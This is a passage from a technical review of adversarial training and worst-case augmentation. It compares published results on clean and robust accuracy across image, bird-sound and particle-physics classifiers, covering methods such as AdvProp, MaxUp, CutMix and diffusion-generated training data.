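*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared random with worst-case augmentation, using the same range of rotations and shifts for both. Raghunathan and colleagues later used that range with robust self-training. Worst-of-10 training took about six times as long as ordinary training.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) reports the same comparison on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a smaller ResNet, averaged over five runs. In both studies, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 already included random flips and small shifts or crops. The table shows clean accuracy.

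| Dataset and study | Ordinary training | Random draw | Worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues | 99.31% | 99.53% | 99.48% |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues | 92.62% | 90.02% | 91.34% |
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 75.96% | 65.96% | 76.14% |
| CIFAR-10, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml | 92.11% | 89.93% | 91.76% |
| SVHN, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml | 95.48% | 93.97% | 96.03% |

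On the three datasets of photographs, choosing the worst draw gave higher clean accuracy than choosing one at random. This is the best evidence in these experiments that confusing variants can help more than random ones. But worst-of-10 training clearly beat ordinary training only on SVHN. Its advantage on ImageNet was 0.18 points, about the size of the sampling error for 50,000 test images. Raghunathan and colleagues later found slight gains on CIFAR-10 from both methods, so the outcome also depends on the network and how it is trained.

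#### Why random rotations lowered accuracy

Random augmentation lowered accuracy partly because the test images looked different from the training images. The ImageNet network trained on random rotations and shifts was more accurate on randomly transformed photographs (68.6%) than on unaltered ones (66.0%). Engstrom and colleagues also had the networks classify several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each test image and take the most common answer. This vote raised the same network's accuracy from 66.0% to 72.4%.

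On CIFAR-10, voting raised clean accuracy from 90.0% to 92.7% for the network trained with random augmentation, and from 91.3% to 93.4% for the network given worst-of-10 training. Both results are higher than the ordinary network's 92.6% without voting. Voting lowered the ordinary network's accuracy to 80.4%, because that network had not learned to handle rotated images. Accuracy on single, upright images therefore understated what the augmented networks had learned.

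#### When rotations need not reduce accuracy

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml also proved that, with unlimited data, robustness to transformations such as rotation need not reduce clean accuracy. They group all the versions of an image that the transformations can produce. They assume that each image belongs to exactly one group and that the correct label depends only on the group. A model then loses no information by giving every image in a group the same prediction. If the data also contain every version in each group, the best ordinary classifier already does this.

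SVHN fits these assumptions fairly well, because house numbers appear at many angles and a small rotation does not change a digit. CIFAR-10 probably contains less of this variation. The theorem does not extend to small pixel changes, because the perturbation sets of different images can overlap. An image halfway between two originals can belong to both sets, even if the originals have different labels.

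The same experiments raise doubts about whether the gain comes from training on the worst case. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml added a penalty for giving different outputs on an image and its transformed version. On SVHN, random augmentation reached between 96.1% and 96.3% accuracy with this penalty, compared with 94.0% without it. They tested four settings, pairing each of two kinds of penalty with the main loss on either the original or the transformed image. In three of the four, random draws gave slightly higher clean accuracy than worst-of-10 draws. Most of the gain on SVHN therefore seems to come from making predictions consistent, which a network can also learn from random transformations.

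On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with the same penalties was 90.8% or lower, which is below the accuracy of ordinary training. Consistent predictions under rotation are evidently not enough to improve clean accuracy on every dataset.

### The worst of a few random variants

MaxUp, Gong and colleagues' method, applies the same idea to stronger augmentations. In their ImageNet experiments, they generated the four random variants of each image with CutMix. CutMix pastes a patch from one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area.

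The gains over ordinary CutMix were small but consistent. A ResNet-50 improved from 78.6% to 78.9%, a ResNet-101 improved from 79.83% to 80.26%, and three networks designed to run efficiently gained between 0.3 and 0.5 points. The largest network tested, a version of EfficientNet-B8, improved from 85.57% to 85.80%, the best published result at the time without extra data.

To save computation, Gong and colleagues started from trained networks and applied MaxUp for only 5 to 20 more passes over the data. Some of the improvement may come from this extra training, unless the CutMix baselines received it too. Each MaxUp update also requires four loss evaluations to pick the worst variant.

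MaxUp trains on a much milder worst case than a gradient attack would find. Suppose the random changes are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input. The noise has a typical length of about $388\sigma$, and an adversary allowed a change of that length could move the image the full $388\sigma$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Of four random draws, the one that goes furthest in that direction moves the image only about $1.03\sigma$ along it on average, and with ten draws the figure is about $1.54\sigma$. MaxUp therefore adds only a small penalty on the loss's sensitivity to input changes, and its results provide little evidence about training on the true worst case.

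### AdvProp: separate normalisation for altered images

Xie and colleagues eventually raised clean accuracy on ImageNet with AdvProp, a method of adversarial training that uses a gradient attack. They suspected that much of the usual loss in clean accuracy occurred because clean and altered images have different statistics and a single network does not process both well.

They first tested this idea with existing training methods. They trained an EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network in a family that runs from B0 to B7, only on images altered by a five-step attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Its clean accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. Switching to clean images for the last part of training recovered most of the loss, raising accuracy to 81.5%. With the same switch, the largest network, B7, reached 84.8%, which was 0.3 points better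 than ordinary training.

#### How the method works

The mismatch matters because of batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks. During training, it subtracts each internal feature's average over the current batch and divides by the feature's standard deviation. At test time, it uses averages stored during training. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. An equal mixture has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Normalised with these statistics, the feature has an average of $-0.71$ on clean test images instead of 0.

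AdvProp trains on the sum of the clean and worst-case losses,

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

but gives the network a second set of normalisation layers for altered images:

1. The program draws a batch of clean images.
2. It computes an altered version of each with projected gradient descent, using the second set of layers.
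3. It computes the loss on the clean images with the main layers and the loss on the altered images with the second set.
4. It adds the two losses and updates the network, whose other weights are the same for both kinds of image.
5. After training, it discards the second set, so the final network is no larger than an ordinary one.

Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with ordinary training and with adversarial training in which clean and altered images share the same normalisation layers. The perturbation budget was 4 throughout. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet.

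| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

#### Network size and attack strength

With separate layers, adversarial training raised the accuracy of every ResNet instead of lowering it. It improved EfficientNet-B7 even without them. Xie and colleagues suggest that earlier ImageNet studies found only losses because they used weaker networks and a budget of 16 rather than 4. But even the largest ResNet lost 1.4 points with shared layers at a budget of 4, so the network's design must matter as well as its size.

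Small EfficientNets gained less from AdvProp than large ones. Xie and colleagues chose the best of four budgets for each network and found that accuracy improved by at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 points for larger ones. The smallest, B0, reached 77.6% with a budget of 1 but 77.1% with a budget of 4, below the 77.3% from ordinary training. A small network may not have enough capacity to learn from both clean images and difficult altered ones.

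The exact form of the attack mattered little. B7 reached 85.3% when the attack had no limit on the total change but kept five steps of the same size. The images only have to be confusing enough for the network to learn something from them, and finding the inner maximum accurately seems unnecessary for clean accuracy.

#### AdvProp and random augmentation

The EfficientNet results above already included AutoAugment, a set of random image transformations chosen by a search procedure. Xie and colleagues also tested AutoAugment and AdvProp separately, starting from basic random crops and flips. For B7, AutoAugment raised accuracy by 0.5 points, AdvProp by 0.9 and the combination by 1.2. For B0, AutoAugment raised it by 0.5 points and AdvProp by only 0.3. The large network thus learned something from worst-case changes that it had not learned from random transformations, although the two methods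 also used different kinds of change.

The rotation experiments suggest that random transformations can also cause a mismatch. Giving AutoAugment images their own normalisation layers raised B0 from 77.6% to 77.9% but made no difference to B7.

AdvProp also needs far more computation than ordinary training, about seven times as much per batch with a five-step attack. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp performed much worse when it was cut to 15 passes over the data to stay within a fixed limit on computation. Part of AdvProp's advantage over ordinary training may therefore depend on the extra computation.

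#### What AdvProp implies about the usual loss

To measure the mismatch directly, Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp networks on clean images using the normalisation layers meant for adversarial images, with all other weights unchanged. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7% for B0 and from 85.2% to 83.3% for B7. Normalisation alone can therefore change clean accuracy by a few percentage points, even if the rest of the network has learned features that support high clean accuracy.

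This weakens the case for attributing every measured loss of accuracy to the discarding of useful but fragile features. It does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which limits the clean and robust accuracy that a single classifier can achieve together. AdvProp in effect trains two classifiers with mostly shared weights, one for clean images and one for altered ones, and keeps the first. That classifier can still use fragile features, and its training does not require it to resist attacks. AdvProp is good evidence that adversarial examples can be useful extra data, but it does not show that minimising adversarial risk gives the most accurate classifier.

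### Test data that differ from the training data

The benefits of AdvProp were larger on unusual images. Xie and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks, without further training, on three harder collections. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs that are hard to classify, for example because of fog or hidden objects. Stylized-ImageNet removes the original textures but keeps the overall shapes. These are the results for EfficientNet-B7:

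| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, shared layers | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, corruption error (lower is better) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

AdvProp improved accuracy by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, ten times its gain on the standard test images. Separate normalisation layers added 4.3 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 0.1 on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues suggest that the networks learned more about overall shape, which would help when textures change. The same networks improved on all three collections, although none of the distortions resembles a small computed pixel change.

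#### Bird recordings

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, studied a shift that occurs in practice. Training recordings usually feature one bird, close up and clear. Monitoring stations in the field record continuously, with wind, background noise and several species calling at once. Heinrich and colleagues trained models on the clear recordings and tested them on field recordings, using seven datasets from different places.

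The experiments used two networks, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, which explains its predictions by comparing a sound with learned examples. Both take a spectrogram as input, an image of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. The adversarial version added a penalty for predictions that changed under a one-step attack. The attack had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 standard deviations of the spectrogram values. The baseline used the same classification loss, ordinary augmentations and optimiser settings.

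They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the recordings containing a species above those without it, and averaged the scores over species. Across the seven datasets, the mean score on unattacked recordings rose from 0.38 for both models to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. A second version of the attack, which changed the network's internal representation as much as possible without using the label, gave smaller gains, to 0.39 and 0.41.

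The improvement varied widely between datasets. AudioProtoPNet's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on noisy recordings with many overlapping calls, but did not change on the dataset where ordinary training already scored 0.68. Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how much each test set differed from its training data, and found that larger differences tended to go with larger gains. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the main attack and 0.75 for the second. With only seven datasets, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

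This study is good evidence that the whole training method helps under a realistic shift. It is weaker evidence that worst-case augmentation itself helps, because the method also perturbs the network's weights during training, and the study did not compare it with perturbing the weights alone or with random changes to the spectrogram. All the test sets come from field stations, so the study did not test the method on new recordings like those in the training set.

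### A small training set in particle physics

Worst-case augmentation can also help when data other than images and sound is scarce. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network, with about 42,000 parameters, to separate simulated particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson from background events. Each event is a list of 30 numbers.

Physicists check simulations by comparing the distribution of each variable and the correlations between variables with real data. The attack therefore looks for changes that fool the classifier while keeping these statistics almost the same across the whole dataset. The perturbation set does not limit the change to each event by a norm, so a single event may change a lot if the overall distributions hardly move.

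Bechtle and colleagues cut the training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000 to create a shortage of data. They trained a baseline network, used it to generate adversarial versions of the training events, and added these to the originals, which at most doubled the dataset. They then trained a new network from scratch on the combined set. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this procedure generates the altered events only once.

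They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random Higgs event a higher score than a random background event. On unaltered test events, augmentation increased this area in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. They also report that augmentation improved results on a second task, identifying sprays of particles called jets, when they cut the training set from about 280,000 events to 70,000.

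The baseline had no augmentation, so random changes under the same constraints might have done as well. The data shortage was also artificial. When data really are scarce, the method is limited in practice because the attack needs enough events to estimate the distributions it must preserve. Bechtle and colleagues expect larger gains on more complex tasks but have not tested this.

### Conditions for a gain

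Worst-case augmentation has helped most when ordinary training left a clear weakness that more varied data could correct. The digit and physics networks had too few examples for their size, and the bird-sound networks had few examples of field conditions. ImageNet has over a million training images, but the largest EfficientNets still had spare capacity and gained more than the small ones.

The changes also have to be mild compared with the patterns that separate the classes. On the full MNIST training set, a budget of 0.1 helped slightly, while 0.3 hurt. On ImageNet, AdvProp used budgets of 1 to 4, while the earlier studies that reported worse performance used 16. Rotations can change pixel values much more, but they helped on SVHN because they leave the digit readable and resemble variation already in the data.

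Most of the successful methods also kept unaltered examples in the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally, AdvProp and the bird-sound method added a clean loss to the adversarial one, and the physics study kept all the original events. The exceptions are the small-sample experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, MaxUp and worst-of-10 training. MaxUp and worst-of-10 training draw their variants from ordinary image transformations, so their altered images are closer to those engineers already use for augmentation.

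Even together, these conditions do not guarantee a gain. ResNets trained with a small budget and half clean data lost accuracy until Xie and colleagues used separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial examples. The gains also do not necessarily require worst-case changes. Among these experiments, only the rotation studies and MaxUp compare random with worst-case selection of the same changes, and on SVHN random selection did about as well as worst-case selection once training also rewarded consistent predictions.

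## Training experiments: adding data and augmentation to adversarial training

AdvProp and similar methods add adversarial examples to ordinary training. Researchers have also added ordinary augmentation and extra images to adversarial training. If adversarial training were the "ultimate" augmentation, these additions should make little difference. Unless stated otherwise, the results here are for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

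### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarially trained networks can get worse on test images if they train for too long, which ordinary networks usually don't. One network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the robust loss on the training images was still going down. The paper calls this robust overfitting and also reports it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. Further training of a public ImageNet model with a budget of 4 reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

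The simplest remedy is to stop training early. With early stopping, plain adversarial training did as well as TRADES, whose published 56.6% robust accuracy also came from the network's best point during training. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains from newer training methods. Using test results to choose the stopping point would be cheating, but using 1,000 held-out training images worked almost as well. For a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, the held-out images gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% using the test results.

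*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) links the decline to the hardest training images. The study ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Robust test accuracy began to fall just as the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest. Removing those images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%.

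Lee and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network can only memorise the hardest images. A network trained on the hardest 5,000 classified nearly all of them correctly under attack, while one that had never seen them had about zero robust accuracy on them. This comparison is partly circular because they chose the images for being difficult. A second experiment is less circular. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.6% clean accuracy, almost as high as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest gave 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

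Hard images can harm robustness but still help clean accuracy. Removing the hardest 10,000 lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%.

### The first tests of augmentation

Augmentation is a standard way to reduce overfitting, so Rice and colleagues tried two popular forms. Cutout blanks out a random square of each image, and MixUp blends two images and their labels. They also added 500,000 unlabelled images, as in robust self-training. The table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet-18.

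| Method | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Cutout and MixUp slowed the decline but hardly improved the best result. Only the extra images clearly improved it, and even then the network needed early stopping because its robust accuracy varied a lot from one pass over the data to the next.

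The baseline that Cutout and MixUp failed to improve already included random flips and crops, so their failure is weaker support for the "ultimate augmentation" view than it seems. *TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) later showed how much flips and crops contribute by training a ResNet-18 with TRADES and changing only the augmentation. Robust accuracy was 22.0% with no augmentation, 28.7% with flips, and 34.4% with flips and crops. Clean accuracy also rose, from 67.2% to 72.3% and then 74.1%.

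Even the best of these results is poor for a ResNet-18, so the gain could be this large because the training procedure was weak. But *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reports nearly the same effect with a larger network and a much better procedure. Random crops, the most common augmentation, raised the network's robust accuracy from 42.3% to 53.7%.

Kozyra and Reinert ran their comparison to test their own method, which penalizes the model's sensitivity in directions where the density of the data changes quickly. The penalty raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation, but with flips and crops it lowered robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2. A method that looks useful without augmentation can evidently do harm with it, so tests of new forms of adversarial training need to include at least flips and crops.

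### Averaging the weights

Rebuffi and colleagues made the stronger augmentations work by combining them with weight averaging. During training, the program keeps a second set of parameters, $\theta'$, and after each update moves it slightly towards the current parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The final model uses $\theta'$. They set $\tau$ to 0.999, so parameters from 1,000 updates ago still have about 37% of the weight of the newest. With their batches of 512 images, 1,000 updates is about ten passes over CIFAR-10.

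The average works much like a vote among several networks. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from a single training run with nearly the same robust accuracy. On the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Combining the snapshots can correct many of these errors if none is much worse than the rest.

Robust overfitting breaks this condition. With crops alone, the later snapshots get steadily worse, and a long average includes too many bad ones. CutMix, the patch-pasting method, keeps robust accuracy roughly level until the end of training. The benefit appears only after averaging, since the best single snapshot with CutMix is no better than the best one with crops, which agrees with Rice and colleagues' earlier finding for Cutout.

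On a WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet with 28 layers and 36 million parameters, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points over crops when both used averaging. Cutout and two other methods that cover or replace patches also gave clear gains, but MixUp added only 0.9 points. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, whereas MixUp worked best when it barely changed the image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust training needs augmentations that preserve fine detail. Pasting a patch keeps the detail within each region, while blending two images destroys it everywhere. Inverting the colours or reducing their number lowered robustness.

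The results depended on the size of the network. All the networks in this table used weight averaging.

| Network | Clean, crops | Clean, CutMix | Robust, crops | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

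The 60.07% was the best published robust accuracy at the time for a network trained without external data. On SVHN, CutMix added only half a point, probably because many of its photographs show several digits, so a pasted patch may contain the wrong one.

### Why strong augmentation can hurt small networks

CutMix lowered the clean accuracy of the two smallest networks by 1.3 and 2.6 points. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, explain such losses with a known bound for models that train on one kind of data and face another:

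$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{error on augmented data}+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda$$

Here $d$ measures how much the augmented images differ from the test images, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single network of the given type can achieve on both. More varied training images reduce overfitting, which lowers the first term, but they may raise $d$. A small network also has a larger $\lambda$ because it lacks the capacity to handle both kinds of image well. Adversarial training demands even more capacity, since the network must also give stable predictions around every image.

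The bound identifies possible causes without measuring them. Addepalli and colleagues tested AutoAugment, which changes colours, contrast and sharpness as well as shape. It lowered the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 50.0% to 48.1%, and that of the much larger WRN-34-10 from 55.6% to 54.0%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the large network lost almost as much as the small one. The rest is probably due to the mismatch between augmented and ordinary images. A recoloured photograph of a dog is still clearly a dog, but attacks alter pixels, and the patterns that fool a network on recoloured images differ from those that fool it on ordinary ones.

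For each image, Addepalli and colleagues make one copy with flips and crops and two with AutoAugment, and attack each copy separately. As in AdvProp, the network uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of augmentation, and a penalty discourages it from giving the copies different predictions. They report that this improved both clean and robust accuracy, even for a ResNet-18, and helped most when training data were scarce.

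### Images from generative models

Robust self-training had shown that hundreds of thousands of extra photographs improve robustness, but such photographs are not always available. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, made their own from the original 50,000 training images:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier and a generative model on the CIFAR-10 training set. Their best generative model was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.
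2. They generated a million images and labelled them with the classifier, which was 95.7% accurate on test images.
3. They trained a new network adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

For a WRN-70-16, this raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 63.6%. With 100 million generated images and five times as many training passes, it reached 66.1%. Training on a million generated images alone gave better robustness than training on the 50,000 original images alone.

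Even crude generated images improved robustness a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew blurry, barely recognisable samples from it. When these made up a fifth of each batch, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points, about twice the usual variation between training runs.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the approach with a newer diffusion model. A WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. Image quality had a large effect on robustness. Cutting the generation process from 20 steps to 5 made the images less realistic by the standard statistical measure, and training on them lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy from 63.4% to 57.8%.

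They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the amount of training the same. The table gives robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10.

| Generated images | Early stopping | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 generated images. Beyond that, more images alone added little, because a network of this size could not make use of them in the training time allowed. With 20 million images and six times as many passes, the same network reached 67.3%. Without generated images, doubling the number of passes had made the network slightly worse.

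The next table compares the main results from this line of research. All the networks are WRN-70-16s except the last, a WRN-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

| Addition to adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crops (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 86.02% | 57.17% |
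| CutMix (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 87.25% | 60.07% |
| 1 million generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 100 million generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million better images (Wang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose by nearly 8 points and robust accuracy by more than 16. Much of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from a shortage of data and computation rather than an unavoidable conflict between clean and robust accuracy. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where the training set is already large. Generated images raised robust accuracy there only from 44.4% to 45.3%.

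### New images and variants of old ones

These results contradict the idea that adversarial training makes other augmentation unnecessary. Part of the reason is that adversarial training is at most the strongest augmentation within the set of perturbations it searches. Flipping or shifting a photograph usually changes many pixels by far more than 8 brightness levels, so the search doesn't reach the flipped or shifted version. It also can't turn a front view of a cat into a side view.

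New examples also contain information that variants of old examples lack. In the two-Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, averaging four independent examples halves the noise, but averaging four variants of one example does not reduce that example's noise, because all four share it.

Experiments that combine augmentation with generated images suggest that augmentation is a partial substitute for new images. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 by 2.9 points without generated images, but by only 0.6 points with a million of them. Wang and colleagues tested five stronger augmentations, including CutMix and AutoAugment, with a million generated images and found that none beat flips and crops.

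Gowal and colleagues measured how new the artificial images were. For each one, they found the most similar image among 10,000 training images, the test images and the other artificial images, using the internal features of a separate network to judge similarity. For MixUp, the closest match was a training image 90% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For the diffusion model, both shares were 29%. MixUp images therefore stay close to what the network has already seen, while diffusion images match unseen photographs about as often as training images.

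A generative model can supply new information even when it is trained on only the same 50,000 images as the classifier. This is probably because its design includes useful assumptions about what images look like, which the classifier lacks.

Training the generator on more real data seems to help further. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Adding images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, robust accuracy reached 31.3%, and clean accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.2%. The second classifier also trained on a larger share of generated images (80% of each batch instead of 60%), so the generator's extra data may not explain the whole difference.

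### Scaling and the projected ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and computation could take this approach. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss with formulas such as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Both $B$ and $E$ get smaller as the generated images become more realistic.

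The fitted formulas showed that earlier researchers had trained overly large networks on too little data. With the same computation as Wang and colleagues' best model, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.6% robust accuracy, almost one percentage point higher. The record of 73.71% took more computation (over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations) and 500 million training samples drawn from the 300 million generated images and the original training set.

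The formulas also predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic generated images. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. These figures are extrapolated very far from results for one family of networks on one small dataset, so the exact values deserve little confidence, and a better architecture or training method could change them. But improvement is clearly slow within the range that Bartoldson and colleagues tested.

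To find out why a ceiling might exist, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. On average, they gave the original label to only about 64% of the images. If people classified all the other images correctly, human accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people are a small sample, and the agreement may be partly luck.

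Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid, using the answers of the three people and of GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images. Some no longer showed any clear object, and others clearly showed an object of the wrong class. Excluding these images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 therefore seems to allow changes that alter the correct label of about 7% of test images. This is possible despite the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes, because an altered image need not match any particular photograph of another class. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also create invalid images. Adversarial training then teaches the network a false label, as with the rotated 6.

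## Comparisons of published models, and measures between average and worst case

A controlled experiment usually covers a few networks from one research group. A survey of published models covers many more, but those models come from different groups with different training methods.

### The accuracy cost across 186 robust models

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for models trained to resist adversarial examples. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lists the model's clean and robust accuracy. It does not include normally trained counterparts of these models, so a reader cannot tell how much the robust training reduced clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models.

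Bunzel subtracted an ordinary model's clean accuracy from each robust model's. One comparison used the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard. Another used an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a related one if nobody had published a figure for that architecture. The table gives averages, with gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best model | Gap, matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
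|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The matched gaps range from 3.5 to 17.5 points, or from 4.0 to 14.0 when only exact matches are counted. For CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the exact-match average equals the 7.9 points that Raghunathan and colleagues measured in a single controlled comparison. The agreement may be partly luck, since the survey averages over very different networks and training methods.

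The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It is a WRN-94-16 whose internal features were adjusted after training. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same type of network for their record. The model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, but only 2.4 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel reports for an ordinary WRN-28-10, a much smaller network.

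Among robust models, clean and robust accuracy tend to improve together. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the $\ell_\infty$ budget average 93.65% clean accuracy, six points more than the average for all 98 models. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Better networks, more data and longer training can raise both clean and robust accuracy, even if robustness still lowers clean accuracy when those three factors are held fixed.

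### Weaknesses of the comparison

Proxies make up 94 of the 184 architecture matches, all of them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They can bias the gap in either direction. For the large WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of a WRN-40-8, which is lower than that of the WRN-28-10. If an ordinary WRN-70-16 would be at least as accurate as the WRN-28-10, this proxy understates the accuracy lost by making the model robust.

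On CIFAR-100 the error seems to be larger and in the other direction. The most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel reports is 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy must therefore be 95.34%, which is exactly the WRN-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The exact-match average of 14.0 avoids this problem but covers only 10 of the 38 models.

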